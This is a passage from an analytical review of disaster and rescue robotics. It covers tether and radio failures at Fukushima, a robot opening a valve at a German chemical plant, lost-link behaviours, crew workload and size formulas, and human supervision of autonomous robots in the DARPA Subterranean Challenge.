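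In February 2012 Quince 2 climbed to the fifth floor of unit 2, past the floor where its predecessor had stopped. Robots with automatic winders still had cable trouble. On 11 July 2012 TEPCO sent Survey Runner, another tracked robot with an automatic winder, into the basement of unit 3. It entered the building at 11:03, and its cable link failed at 14:09. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 3 Reactor Building Basement Torus Room* (2012) reports that the crew had finished almost all the planned photographs and dose measurements, but the robot and its sound-recording equipment stayed behind. Survey Runner also carried the relay equipment for the rescue procedure, but that equipment could only help if another robot reached it.

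Two more cases followed that year. In November, a winder fault kept a robot called FRIGO-MA out of a mission in unit 3, so the crew sent a PackBot and Quince 2, which had been intended as FRIGO-MA's rescuer. In December, a small vehicle connected by cable to a four-legged Toshiba robot could no longer pull the cable past an obstacle, and the operators lost remote control of the winder. Toshiba's engineers planned to add a cable feeder and a camera to show the winding, though each such fix gives the supervisor one more thing to monitor.

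A cable or winder failed four times in about 14 months, each time on a different design. METI's record is not a complete log of hours, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but the failures suggest that the problem was dragging cable through wrecked buildings rather than one faulty winder.

The smallest machines cannot drag a cable far. In February 2024 TEPCO flew small drones inside unit 1 and sent in a snake-shaped robot with a radio relay to cover the area where they flew, according to AFP's *Drones, snake robot enter wrecked Japan nuclear reactor*. For unit 3 it used 95-gram drones that flew for about eight minutes, according to World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor*. A crew that loses contact with such a drone has little time to reconnect before the battery runs out.

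### The German chemical plant

In November 2024 a fire damaged a chemical plant in Germany. Two weeks later one of its reactors turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The plant stopped production and kept everyone about 200 metres away. To make the gas safe, somebody had to let in an inert gas by turning a valve beside the reactor at least 45 degrees, but turning the valve might itself cause an explosion. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotics task force turned the valve.

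The team chose a Telemax, a commercial robot small enough for people to carry up the narrow staircase. They practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot could reach it only at the risk of tipping over. The plant's locksmith shop therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end that could pull the lever without an exact grip. Because the operators were more than 200 metres away, the team placed two radio repeaters on nearby roofs.

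The researchers had already built a module for this robot with a laser scanner, depth and thermal cameras, and computers running their own search and exploration software. The module communicated over Wi-Fi, but the team had no time to set up a link over that distance, partly because nobody could enter the building and its steel-reinforced brick walls badly weakened the signal. Only the manufacturer's radio could cover the range. It had little bandwidth and a closed interface that could not carry the module's data, so the team left the module behind.

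The operators steered by hand, using three cameras and a diagram of the robot's joints. They took about ten minutes to cover a short distance through the dark building. A member of the plant's crisis team sat with them, identified the right reactor in the pictures, and helped them find the valve. The fire brigade had planned to fly a drone indoors to give them a second view of the arm, but its radio signal did not penetrate far enough, so the crew abandoned the flight. The operators opened the valve without the second view. A second drone outside the building filmed a flowmeter, which confirmed that the inert gas was flowing.

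Mapping, collision avoidance and automatic driving are meant to help an operator who can't see well. Here, the conditions that made this help desirable also prevented its use, because the assistance software required a better link than manual control. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think automatic driving to a chosen point would have been particularly useful, since the team knew in advance where the reactor was.

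Better Wi-Fi alone would not have changed the outcome, because the module had no protection against water or the corrosive air in the building, which was reason enough to remove it. The researchers also admit that research software can't guarantee reliable operation, and a crew might well prefer to steer the robot manually when turning a potentially explosive valve, however good the software is. The case for assistance is strongest for the drive to the reactor.

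A robot can work autonomously over a weak link. Software that runs entirely on the robot needs only a destination, which takes a few bytes, and can report "arrived" or "stuck" in a few more. But a weak link cannot carry the evidence the supervisor needs to check such a report, such as live video or a detailed map. She then has to choose between letting the software run without being able to monitor it properly and controlling the robot manually through a poor picture. To preserve at least a record, the researchers suggest cheap, disposable sensor modules that store their data on board even when they cannot transmit it.

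The same choice may arise at Fukushima. Kim (김, 2026), citing the Japanese press, reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that Japan's government and TEPCO plan to use robots under autonomous AI control in the clean-up. Candidates include survey drones and robot arms that cut and remove pipes. A survey drone that loses contact can perhaps finish its flight, but it is harder to decide what an arm should do if it loses contact halfway through cutting a pipe.

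### What the robot should do when contact breaks

A robot's lost-link behaviour is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. The supervisor can't correct the robot while contact is lost, so she or the designer has to choose the behaviour beforehand. Five lost-link behaviours are common.

| Behaviour | Safe if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is stable, and somebody can restore contact or fetch it | It may slide or fall, blocks the only way out, or stands where nobody can reach it |
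| Retreat along the same route | The route is still open and the robot can find it without help | The robot trails a cable, is gripping something, or has people behind it |
| Continue the task | The rest of the task is predictable and a mistake would do little harm | People may enter the area, or the next step is irreversible |
| Return to upload data | The findings can wait and the battery will last for the trip back | Rescuers need the findings at once, or the robot may not survive to deliver them |
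| Drop relay nodes on the way | The robot places each node before contact fails, within range of the last | The nodes run out, or one of them fails and cuts off everything beyond it |

Stopping is not always safe, though it is the obvious default for a ground robot because the worst alternative is to keep moving on its last command. S.H. found that a PackBot could pause halfway up a staircase, but the 250-kilogram Warrior was liable to slide if it stopped there because its two tracks gripped unevenly. In training, his Warrior slid down the stairs and one of its tracks punched a hole in a plaster wall. A drone stops by hovering, which is safe only until the battery runs low.

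Whether a robot should retreat depends on what it is doing. A robot that has driven round a corner and lost its radio signal can usually get it back by reversing a few metres. At the German plant, reversing would have been dangerous once the rope loop was around the valve lever, because the robot would have pulled on the valve with nobody watching. Retreating would not have helped Quince, because its link could not be restored and its broken cable lay somewhere along the route.

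A robot that keeps working after it loses contact, or that deliberately works out of range and returns with its data, avoids the problem of walls blocking the signal, but its supervisor learns everything late. If Quince had stored its readings for delivery at the exit, TEPCO would have lost the whole survey when the robot failed on the third floor. If bandwidth allows, sending a low-quality stream while the link lasts and keeping the full recording on board protects against losing either the link or the robot.

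Unlike the other four methods, relay nodes require the robot to act before the link fails. Teams in the Subterranean Challenge, an American robotics competition in tunnels and caves, had robots drop the nodes as they moved. This works well in long passages with few bends. In a reactor building, where Koyanagi's team found that antennas had to be in sight of one another, a robot could run out of nodes within a few rooms.

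The robot also needs a rule for telling a lost connection from a brief dropout. When the truck ran over the cable at unit 3, the link dropped out briefly. Robots programmed to retreat at the first interruption would have set off through rubble and a large puddle two or three times, and might have run over their own cable. A sensible sequence for a ground robot on firm footing is to stop at once, wait long enough for a brief dropout to pass, and then try to retreat. The right waiting time depends on the place and the battery. The supervisor also has to know the waiting time, because the two robots may meet on the stairs if she sends a second one to the last known position after the first has started back.

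## Crew size, workload and fatigue

The number of people a robot needs depends on how much work there is and how much of it each person can manage. One operator may have to interpret a poor picture, handle a cable and remember what the robot will do if it loses contact. In a disaster, she may also be wearing a gas mask and have slept only three hours.

### Murphy's resource model

Murphy treats an operator's attention and thinking capacity as limited and describes three kinds of demand on them. Task demands depend on the robot's task and equipment, so a new sensor or a night flight raises them. Perceptual demands come from making sense of a distant place through a camera, often from an unfamiliar angle. Teamwork demands come from dealing with other people, including the experts and decision makers who looked over operators' shoulders during the Hurricane Harvey response in 2017. Operators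 become more likely to make errors as the total demand approaches their capacity.

An emergency may raise any of these demands, and it always reduces responders' capacity to meet them. Responders sleep little and badly, and they worry about the disaster and whether the robot will work. Protective gear adds to their fatigue.

Suppose, in invented units, that a rested pilot has a capacity of 10 and a routine flight takes 3 for the task, 3 for perception and 2 for teamwork. She has 2 to spare, so she can handle a new camera that adds 1. If several nights of little sleep cut her capacity to 7, the routine flight is too much for her even with the old camera.

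Murphy separates novel events from emergencies. In a novel event, something has changed about the robot, the mission, the people, or the place where the robot or the people work. The crew can still rest beforehand, take breaks and set its own pace. In an emergency, the responsible authority has declared the situation time-critical, and the crew is under strain even if everything else is familiar. At Fukushima, bomb-disposal robots opened doors and looked around, as they do in ordinary police and military work, but a slow or failed mission would have had serious consequences. A drone normally used to track vehicles in the desert inspected the reactor buildings, so its mission was novel as well as an emergency. Murphy's 2019 slides describe trying new things during an emergency as the worst case.

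The model simplifies the theory it comes from. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several partly separate mental resources, so listening interferes less with looking than a second visual task would. Murphy's single total loses this distinction, which matters for crew size because listening to a teammate takes some of the operator's attention but may save her a good deal of looking. The model also has no units. Murphy was still working on ways to quantify the effects when she published it, and so far it explains errors afterwards better than it predicts them.

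### Kilauea and Hurricane Michael

Murphy applies the model to two 2018 drone deployments by her Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, from 14 to 19 May, five pilots in three squads made 28 flights by day and 16 by night. They had flown in from three mainland states and were jet-lagged. They usually worked 150 to 400 metres from the volcano, in deafening noise. They had no predictable schedule. On 17 and 18 May they worked for more than 24 hours because a crew that had finished a full day shift got a call to fly that night.

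Eleven pilots in six squads made 80 flights from 11 to 14 October during the response to Hurricane Michael in Florida. They worked from early morning to sundown, with only one mission at night. Eight team members slept on cots in an emergency operations centre about two hours' drive from the damage.

| What may have changed | Kilauea, night of 14 May | Hurricane Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | New thermal camera | Models the pilots knew well |
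| Mission | Routine survey | Mostly familiar surveys, plus a search for missing people |
| Robot's surroundings | Darkness, and a small landing area among power lines | 200-foot height limit, with other drones and aircraft nearby |
| People | Pilot had not flown this drone for over a month | Five pilots new to the team; two unfamiliar or out of practice with the mapping software |
| People's surroundings | Gas masks, darkness, explosions | Much less restrictive |

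The night of 14 May had the most changes at once, but Murphy records no human error. The drone developed a fault on its first flight. On the second, electromagnetic interference disrupted its compass and made it change direction at random, so the pilot had to work harder to steer it. The crew still completed the survey.

The errors came later, on easier work. On the night of 16 May the team had to map a site it had already visited. On the first two flights, the drone failed to record the pictures correctly. The crew then checked each step of the set-up in more and more detail, and the third flight succeeded. Murphy presumes the pilot or data manager made a mistake in the set-up, but doesn't rule out a software fault. The next day a pilot lost time because the altitude limit from an earlier job on the mainland was still set.

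Murphy blames lack of sleep for both errors, because she sees nothing else that had changed. She may well be right about the mapping flight. Her explanation is less convincing for the altitude limit, because the move from the mainland to Hawaii was also a change, and a rested pilot could have overlooked the old setting too. The shift of more than 24 hours explains neither error, since the mapping trouble came the night before it and the altitude problem came during its first day. Murphy lists no error from the night that followed. If fatigue caused the errors, it probably built up over several days with too little rest.

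At Hurricane Michael, several squads mislabelled their data, and the data manager had to correct the labels. Murphy suggests that some pilots did not know the rules well, and that fatigue, excitement and the rush to finish before dark made them careless.

The other error could have caused a collision. Two squads were mapping adjoining areas, and one drew its area so that it overlapped the other's. By coincidence, both chose starting points that put their drones in the overlap at the same time and height. The more experienced squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and broke off its mission. It is unclear whether the other squad noticed anything.

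Murphy describes the errors at Michael as minor and those at Kilauea as more notable. But the near miss was the most dangerous error, and it happened to the team with the more regular hours. With so few errors, the two cases can't show that greater fatigue leads to worse mistakes. The near miss happened because the squads had failed to coordinate, and comparing the two flight plans before take-off would have revealed the overlap however tired anyone was.

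### Protecting a tired crew

A crew can often limit novelty more easily than fatigue. Murphy advises against introducing new equipment or software during a deployment, and recommends setting aside a place where pilots can practise rusty skills before the mission. But crews can't always avoid new software. During Hurricane Harvey, a drone manufacturer's mandatory update introduced a dangerous bug. The crews were tired and a little out of practice, and the update took away part of the advantage of flying familiar drones on familiar missions.

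Murphy expects crews to break minimum rest periods, the obvious protection against fatigue, when people are in danger. She points out that losing a drone over a lava field matters little compared with getting civilians out safely. That argument is sound for a drone flying alone over lava, but weaker when a tired pilot's drone shares the air with crewed aircraft, as at Hurricane Michael.

Other measures require fewer resources. Murphy recommends using checklists, rehearsing, avoiding unnecessary conversation during a flight, keeping onlookers away from the pilot, and keeping the number of newcomers in each squad low.

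Giving software more of the work may not help an exhausted crew, because supervising the software is also work and operators may not trust a function they use only in a crisis. Murphy therefore wants crews to use automation routinely or not at all. She sees no reason to reserve it for extraordinary situations if it is good enough to replace a tired person.

### Two people with one robot

Murphy's best-known argument for larger crews is that two people sharing a ground robot are nine times as likely to find a victim as one person alone. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) explains why a second person might help so much. In exercises before 2001, Murphy's group had seen that a lone operator could drive past a victim directly in front of the robot, because driving through rubble left little attention for searching. The article compares the second person to a passenger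 who helps a driver look for an address in an unfamiliar town.

The figure comes from a 2004 paper by Burke and Murphy. It is probably based on a field study of 28 robot operators, summarized in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* by Burke, Murphy and colleagues. Operators who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the search were rated as having better situation awareness and found the victim more often. If this is the study behind the figure, the researchers compared operators who talked a lot with operators who talked less, and did not assign some robots to one person and others to two. As with the Miami drill, it is unclear whether talking helped or whether capable operators talk more.

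The meaning of "nine times" is also unclear. *Up from the Rubble* says that pairs are nine times more likely to find a victim, while Murphy's paper on emergencies calls them "nine times better". If this is a ratio of probabilities, lone operators found the victim in at most 11 per cent of searches, since pairs could not exceed 100 per cent. It may instead be a ratio of odds, the result given by a common statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Then lone operators might have succeeded 40 per cent of the time and pairs 86 per cent, only about twice as often. Neither paper gives the success rates.

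In *RSVP*, Burke (2006) ran a more controlled test of how a second person helps. At training exercises in California and New Jersey, 25 pairs of rescue workers searched a rubble pile for mannequins with a robot. Each pair worked with and without a shared view from the robot's camera, both side by side and apart. The shared view predicted how many mannequins they found, though only just at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the results differed between the two sites. Working side by side or apart made no significant difference to the number found. These results suggest that the second person should see what the operator sees, but they don't show how much better two people are than one, because every team had two.

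I would still assign two people to each robot in rubble. The exercises in which lone operators drove past victims are good evidence of the problem, and rescue workers already work at least in pairs, so a second searcher adds little burden. The evidence for the number nine is much weaker.

### The three-person drone crew

The three-person drone crew dates from the months after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when Murphy's team inspected damaged multi-storey buildings on the Gulf Coast with a small unmanned helicopter. Over eight days, they flew it one to three metres from the walls, for five to eight minutes at each face of a building. NSF's *Robots to the rescue* quotes Murphy as saying that the US Army thought one person was enough. Her team's workload analysis indicated that one person could not safely fly so close to a building while taking photographs. They settled on one person to fly, one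 to look, and one as safety officer. The advice was unpopular because it made flights more complicated and expensive.

Murphy says this has become standard practice throughout the world, but her own squads had changed it by 2018. At Kilauea, two of the three squads had a pilot, a visual observer and a data manager, and the third had no data manager. At Michael, most squads had one or more pilots and usually an observer. The observer does much of the safety officer's job, and the data manager works mostly after landing. Nobody in these squads handled only the camera, perhaps because software takes the pictures on a mapping flight.

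Murphy and Burke turned the experience into a formula for the number of people a robot team needs to work safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The formula counts one person to watch each vehicle, one to watch each payload (whatever the robot carries for the mission, usually a camera), and one to watch over the whole operation. For one drone with one camera, it gives three people, as after Katrina. If software handles the camera and nobody has to watch the pictures during the flight, it gives two, which fits most of the squads at Michael.

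The formula is harder to apply to ground robots because it has no term for a tether. Crews at the World Trade Center needed one person just for the tether, and more than half of that person's work was helping the robot into a better position or getting it back. It is also unclear whether a thermal camera and an ordinary camera on the same drone count as one payload or two.

Sharing a safety officer between drones barely reduces the number of people needed. The formula gives five people for two drones with a camera each, compared with six for two separate crews. The team still needs more than two people per drone, however many such drones it adds. The formula also covers only one shift. Keeping one drone available day and night takes six people, in two 12-hour shifts of three, and the Kilauea deployment shows the effects of having no relief crew.

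### How many robots one person can handle

Other researchers have tried to work out how many robots one person can control. Their best-known formula gives this number, called the fan-out:

robots = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up to that level. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes the formula as one of the few attempts to predict an upper limit. The formula assumes that the robots are alike and work independently.

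Suppose each robot runs alone for 4 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of attention (its interaction time). Each robot occupies the supervisor for 1 minute of every 5-minute cycle, so she can handle five robots in turn. If fatigue doubles the interaction time to 2 minutes, each robot occupies her for 2 minutes of a 6-minute cycle, and she can handle only three. If wind or rough ground also cuts the neglect time to 2 minutes, she can handle only two.

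Even the figure of five is optimistic, because it leaves the supervisor no spare time. If one robot needs 3 minutes of her attention, the others have to wait. She also has to work out what each robot is doing before she can help it. If that takes a minute each time, the interaction time doubles and she is back to three robots, even if she isn't tired.

Scholtz's *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* measured both the time people needed to intervene with semi-autonomous vehicles and the time they needed to understand the situation. It concluded that one operator could feasibly handle two such vehicles in desert and in woodland. The IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* reports a study of remote supervision that settled on five vehicles per operator. The operators found clear, timely messages from the vehicles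 useful, but too many messages distracted them.

One person can supervise many more robots when the robots are more autonomous. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that, in an American military research programme on robot swarms in cities, one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. By Murphy and Burke's formula, 100 robots with one camera each would need 201 people.

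### Why the formulas disagree

The two formulas give such different answers mainly because they are meant for different kinds of work. The fan-out formula applies to robots that can work usefully while nobody is watching. A robot in rubble usually can't, because its operator is steering it and searching through its camera the whole time. The same was true of the helicopter flown beside the damaged buildings after Katrina. In these cases the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out formula gives one robot per person.

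The formula always gives at least one robot per operator, even if the neglect time is zero and however difficult the work is. It therefore cannot be used to find out whether a robot needs two or three people, which is what Murphy and Burke were trying to learn.

The formulas also count different jobs. Fan-out covers only the attention needed to keep the robots working acceptably, while Murphy and Burke's formula adds people to examine the pictures and watch for danger. Nobody can study 100 live videos at once, so a person supervising a swarm has to let software choose what she sees or have other people examine the pictures. CRASAR's *Collaboration at a Distance! TU Delft* argues that the real ratio is 1,000 people using the data from one robot, rather than one person controlling 1,000 robots.

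Greater autonomy can reduce the number of pilots without reducing the number of people needed to look at the results. In some missions it may increase that number, because more robots collect more pictures.

Experiments don't give a single safe ratio either. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) examined 53 works, mainly with military uses in mind. Giving an operator more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but the effect on performance was inconsistent. Automation and better displays offset some of the added load. At that time, most military vehicles of this kind still needed several people each. The 100-robot swarm shows how much that has changed for some tasks, but Murphy and Burke's formula is still the better starting point for a search through rubble.

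### Japan's unused nuclear robots

Both formulas assume that someone is ready to operate the robots. In September 1999, workers at a Japanese nuclear fuel plant poured too much enriched uranium into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Stopping it exposed other workers to high doses of radiation. Three Japanese organisations then built robots for future nuclear accidents, but *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012) reports that these robots could not work when that accident happened in 2011.

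The RESQ family of robots had been sitting in their transport containers. Their owner, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, lacked the budget to maintain them and had no trained operators. It asked the manufacturer for help, but the earthquake had damaged the manufacturer's facilities, the original engineer had left the company, and some parts were no longer available. The robots then turned out to be unsuited to the conditions at Fukushima anyway.

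The agency rebuilt one of them as JAEA-3, with an instrument for finding sources of gamma radiation. It planned to control the robot from a vehicle parked in the entrance of unit 2, but the radiation there was too high for the operators. So the engineers divided the equipment into parts that people could carry in through an opening 70 centimetres wide. The robot itself weighed about 70 kilograms and needed two carriers with shoulder belts. The engineers expected the crew to spend three to four hours in protective suits and full-face masks. JAEA-3 went in on 23 September 2011, more than six months after the earthquake. It had no camera for driving, so a PackBot went with it to provide a view. JAEA-3 detected strong gamma radiation coming from a concrete plug in the reactor's shielding.

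Quince was ready by June, but its crew had to learn the job after the disaster. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and Okada report that Quince's future operators from TEPCO trained in a laboratory while the developers fitted it with equipment for its first mission.

Kawatsuma and colleagues conclude that the major lessons concerned organisation, the scheme for operating the robots, and systemization, which presumably means planning the robots, their transport, control equipment and crews together. They stress the need to have an emergency response scheme in place.

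TEPCO waited about three weeks after the operators' training before sending PackBots into the reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi. Better maintenance would not have shortened that delay. To use robots in the first days of a disaster, an agency needs people who know the machines and somebody with the authority to send them in. Most rescue teams get only a few calls a year, so their operators have to practise between calls to keep up their skills.

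## From driving robots to directing them

One person can supervise several robots only if the robots can work unattended, and the hand-steered robots at the World Trade Center and Fukushima could not. The most ambitious attempt to change this was the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held underground between 2019 and 2021. Under its rules, a team had little chance of doing well if it steered its robots by hand.

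### Why the competition forced autonomy

Each team had an hour to search a course it had never seen. The targets included mannequins representing survivors, backpacks, ropes, drills, mobile phones and a source of carbon dioxide. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. The final had a $5 million prize pool and took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern, a former limestone mine in Kentucky, according to Oregon State University's *Oregon State joins forces with Carnegie Mellon to tackle DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. The course contained 40 objects and combined tunnels, caves and urban spaces such as a subway platform.

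The robots soon lost radio contact underground. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes how CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, planned for this. Its robots dropped radio relays on the way in but could carry only a few, so the network usually covered little more than the area around the entrance. Beyond that area, each robot searched alone. It delivered its findings by driving back into range or by meeting a faster robot that took them back.

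DARPA also allowed only one person, the human supervisor, to see the robots' data and send them commands. It meant this rule to limit human intervention and push the teams towards autonomy. In the final, four teammates could lift the robots into place and set up the hardware, but they had no access to the controls. A supervisor with four robots has at most 15 minutes of the hour for each, and less if she spends time launching them or checking what they have found. While she steers one, the other three have to work on their own or stand still.

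### What the supervisor did

A team led by the Australian science agency CSIRO tied for the top score in the final and came second on a tie-break. Its supervisor could choose anything from joystick steering to full autonomy. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that directed autonomy worked best.

In the CSIRO system, the robots generate most of their own tasks, such as exploring a side passage, returning to radio range to exchange data, or going back when the battery is low. They bid for each task, and the best placed and equipped robot takes it. The supervisor can add a task, such as going to a certain point or dropping a relay node, and the robots bid for it like any other. She can also mark a region of the map as a priority, which can apply either to the places inside the region or to every route that passes through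 it.

Prioritizing routes is especially useful where nobody knows how far a space extends. If a robot finds the mouth of an unmapped tunnel, the supervisor can't outline the tunnel, but she can mark its mouth, which prioritizes everything behind it.

The bidding is only as good as the rewards designers attach to each task. Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues (2024) note in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* that the CSIRO team found these rewards hard to set and had to adjust them for different surroundings.

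*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes the four main ways the winning team's supervisor could assign tasks to a robot.

| Supervisor's instruction | What the robot did by itself |
|---|---|
| Explore an area and stay in contact | Chose its own route, and went back along its path if it lost the link |
| Explore out of contact for a set time | Kept exploring without a link, then returned to radio range |
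| Go to a chosen edge of the mapped area | Found its way there and began to explore |
| Go to a chosen point (a last resort) | Looked for a passable route |

For each task, the supervisor could choose whether a robot stayed in contact or explored out of contact, and that choice also set what the robot would do if it lost its link. A walking robot that had not moved for a set time retraced its path without an order. The team left the supervisor to decide where to place relay nodes, because nobody can reliably predict how radio signals will travel underground.

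### Relieving the supervisor

The supervisor still had plenty to do, and operator errors made up a significant fraction of CERBERUS's mistakes in the first two rounds of the competition. The team blamed the pressure, too little practice in unknown places, and the need to control several robots from several computers. For the final, it moved everything to one computer. One display showed the map, the position and current activity of each robot, and the objects found so far. Another let the supervisor command one selected robot, and only that robot could send images. This saved bandwidth and kept the supervisor's attention on one robot, but she had to switch to another robot to see its video.

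CoSTAR worked on improving setup in the minutes before a robot enters the course. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) estimate that setting up and launching four robots involves about 60 tasks, many of which must be done in a certain order. In the 2020 round, a crew member followed a paper checklist and told the supervisor what to do next. The team then wrote a software assistant, Copilot, to do this instead.

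The first version of Copilot disappointed the team. It planned the tasks and listed them on the screen, so the supervisor had less to remember. But she still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the results, which meant more clicking. The revised version performed many of the tasks itself, checked whether each had worked, retried the ones that failed, and updated the plan about every 1.5 seconds. It still required the supervisor to make certain decisions, such as giving final permission for a robot to enter the course.

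In 2020, CoSTAR took more than 5.5 minutes to launch each robot. In its first preliminary run at the final, the team got six robots onto the course in 5 minutes 31 seconds. At the faster pace, the fourth robot would start searching about 18 minutes earlier. Copilot can't account for all of the improvement, because the team had also redesigned the rest of the interface and gained another year of experience.

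The new interface combined the robots' status, the map and the controls in one application. During the prize run, the supervisor temporarily went back to an older debugging tool because the new interface did not show each robot's estimate of how risky the ground around it was. A simpler interface can leave out information a supervisor needs when a robot does something unexpected.

Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, let its supervisor adjust each robot's autonomy during the run. She could steer it, send it to a point or leave it to explore. Sriganesh and colleagues, who worked on the team, later included a mode between steering a robot and sending it to a point, in which the supervisor sets a direction with the joystick and the software avoids obstacles. Human aides also reminded Team Explorer's supervisor of tasks that were due, much as Copilot did for CoSTAR.

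A team could also send fewer robots. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), a report on the University of Colorado's team MARBLE, found that the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew. For the final, MARBLE sent only four robots so that its supervisor could keep track of them. CoSTAR had tested 11 vehicles at once but preferred six, mainly because more would have overloaded the radio network.

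### One supervisor's hour

MARBLE came third with 18 objects. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed timeline of the team's prize run and describes the robots as highly autonomous. Apart from the launches, the supervisor took over with a joystick only five times.

Those five takeovers lasted 18 minutes in total, which was about a tenth of the robots' combined running time but 30 per cent of the supervisor's hour. A fleet can be almost fully autonomous and still take up a large part of one person's attention.

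Two of the takeovers were well worth the time, together leading to eight of the team's 18 finds. In one, the supervisor steered a robot through a narrow cave passage, and in the other, spent almost ten minutes driving a robot through fog that its planning software could not handle. Two short takeovers were meant to keep robots from wandering out of the course, though the robots would probably have stayed inside anyway. In the last takeover, the supervisor spent more than three minutes trying to get a robot down a staircase and failed because the link kept dropping out.

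During the same hour, the supervisor received information about three other objects but missed them because of the workload. Even if steering caused all three misses, the two successful takeovers did more good than harm. But the supervisor had time for them only because the other robots needed no help at the time.

### The same robots with and without direction

The competition results cannot show how much the supervisor contributed, because every team had one. Robinson and colleagues, from Monash University and CSIRO, therefore ran the same robots with and without human direction.

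The researchers began with the logs of four one-hour runs by the CSIRO team in natural caves in Queensland. The operators had steered the robots only 3.6 per cent of the time, and all four runs earned the same score. The researchers wondered whether the robots needed directing at all.

They then carried out 12 half-hour missions over three days at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane, usually with two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot. Each day they rearranged fences and barrels to make a new course and hid 16 objects in it. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, did two missions on each course. In the first, the operator had full control of the robots. In the second, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point and then had to leave them alone. Safety observers walked behind the robots in both kinds of mission and could press an emergency stop.

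| Six missions of each kind | With direction | Without direction | Gain over autonomy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 | 11% |
| Area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² | 11% |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m | 14% |
| Average time to the first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s | |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 | |

Robinson and colleagues report gains of 10.5 per cent for objects, 10.6 per cent for area and 12.7 per cent for distance. Their figures are slightly lower because they divide each difference by the mean of the two conditions instead of the result for autonomy alone.

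The operators spent much more time directing the robots than steering them. Directed autonomy took up 70 per cent of mission time and full autonomy 12 per cent, while joystick steering averaged about two minutes per mission. They intervened mostly to save time, to get a robot through a narrow gap, or to send one to a part of the course that the others had missed.

Directing was also harder work than the autonomous missions, in which the operators only had to confirm finds. Both operators rated directing significantly higher for mental and physical demands, time pressure and effort, but did not rate their own performance significantly better. One said watching was less stressful but a little more frustrating, because he wanted to jump in and help.

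### How much the comparison shows

The difference in objects found comes mostly from one pair of missions. With direction and without it, the six pairs found 15 and 15 objects, 16 and 13, 14 and 7, 14 and 14, 15 and 14, and 16 and 16. The directed robots therefore did better in three pairs and equally well in three. (The autonomous finds in this list add up to 79. The published total of 81 seems to include two that came after time had run out.)

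In the pair where the directed robots found 14 objects and the autonomous robots found 7, an extra obstacle had narrowed the way into part of the course. The directed robots got past it with the operator's help, but the autonomous robots never searched much of the area beyond it. One autonomous robot also caught on plastic fencing, and an observer had to stop it. In the other autonomous mission on the same course, the robots found 14 objects. The difference between these two autonomous missions was as large as the biggest gain from direction in any pair. Excluding this pair, the directed robots found 76 of 80 objects and the autonomous robots found 72.

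The figures on safety are weaker still. The difference between two events with direction and three without could easily be chance, and one of the three was a fall in which nobody pressed the stop. Robinson and colleagues convert these counts into one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with direction and one per 371 without. But six half-hour missions with three or four robots add up to only about 570 robot-minutes, so both intervals should be about half as long, though the ratio between them stays the same.

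Each course contained one mannequin, the object that matters most in a rescue, and the robots found it in all 12 missions. According to the logged times, they took a little over three minutes on average with direction and a little over four without.

The directed mission always came first. This made the test fairer in one respect, because an operator who had already watched the robots explore a course would have known where to send them. But anything that got worse between the two missions, such as the condition of the robots or the course, put the autonomous mission at a disadvantage. The order may also help explain why operators reviewed finds faster in the autonomous missions, since they had recently seen the same objects in the same places.

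Two operators are too few to represent supervisors in general, and these two were among the few people who knew the system best. A firefighter with a day's training might direct the robots less well, or interrupt them when they were doing fine. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels, and found that novices stepped in earlier than more experienced users. Even the two expert operators had misjudged their robots. After watching the autonomous missions, they said they would intervene less in future, and one recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over had caused robots to roll over and damaged them.

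The researchers also placed the relay nodes before the missions, because the robots could not choose where to drop them. Somebody has to make those decisions in a real tunnel, so placing the nodes in advance may have made the operators look less useful than they are. It may also have had the opposite effect, because a supervisor can't direct a robot that is out of range underground, and these operators could reach the robots over most of the course.

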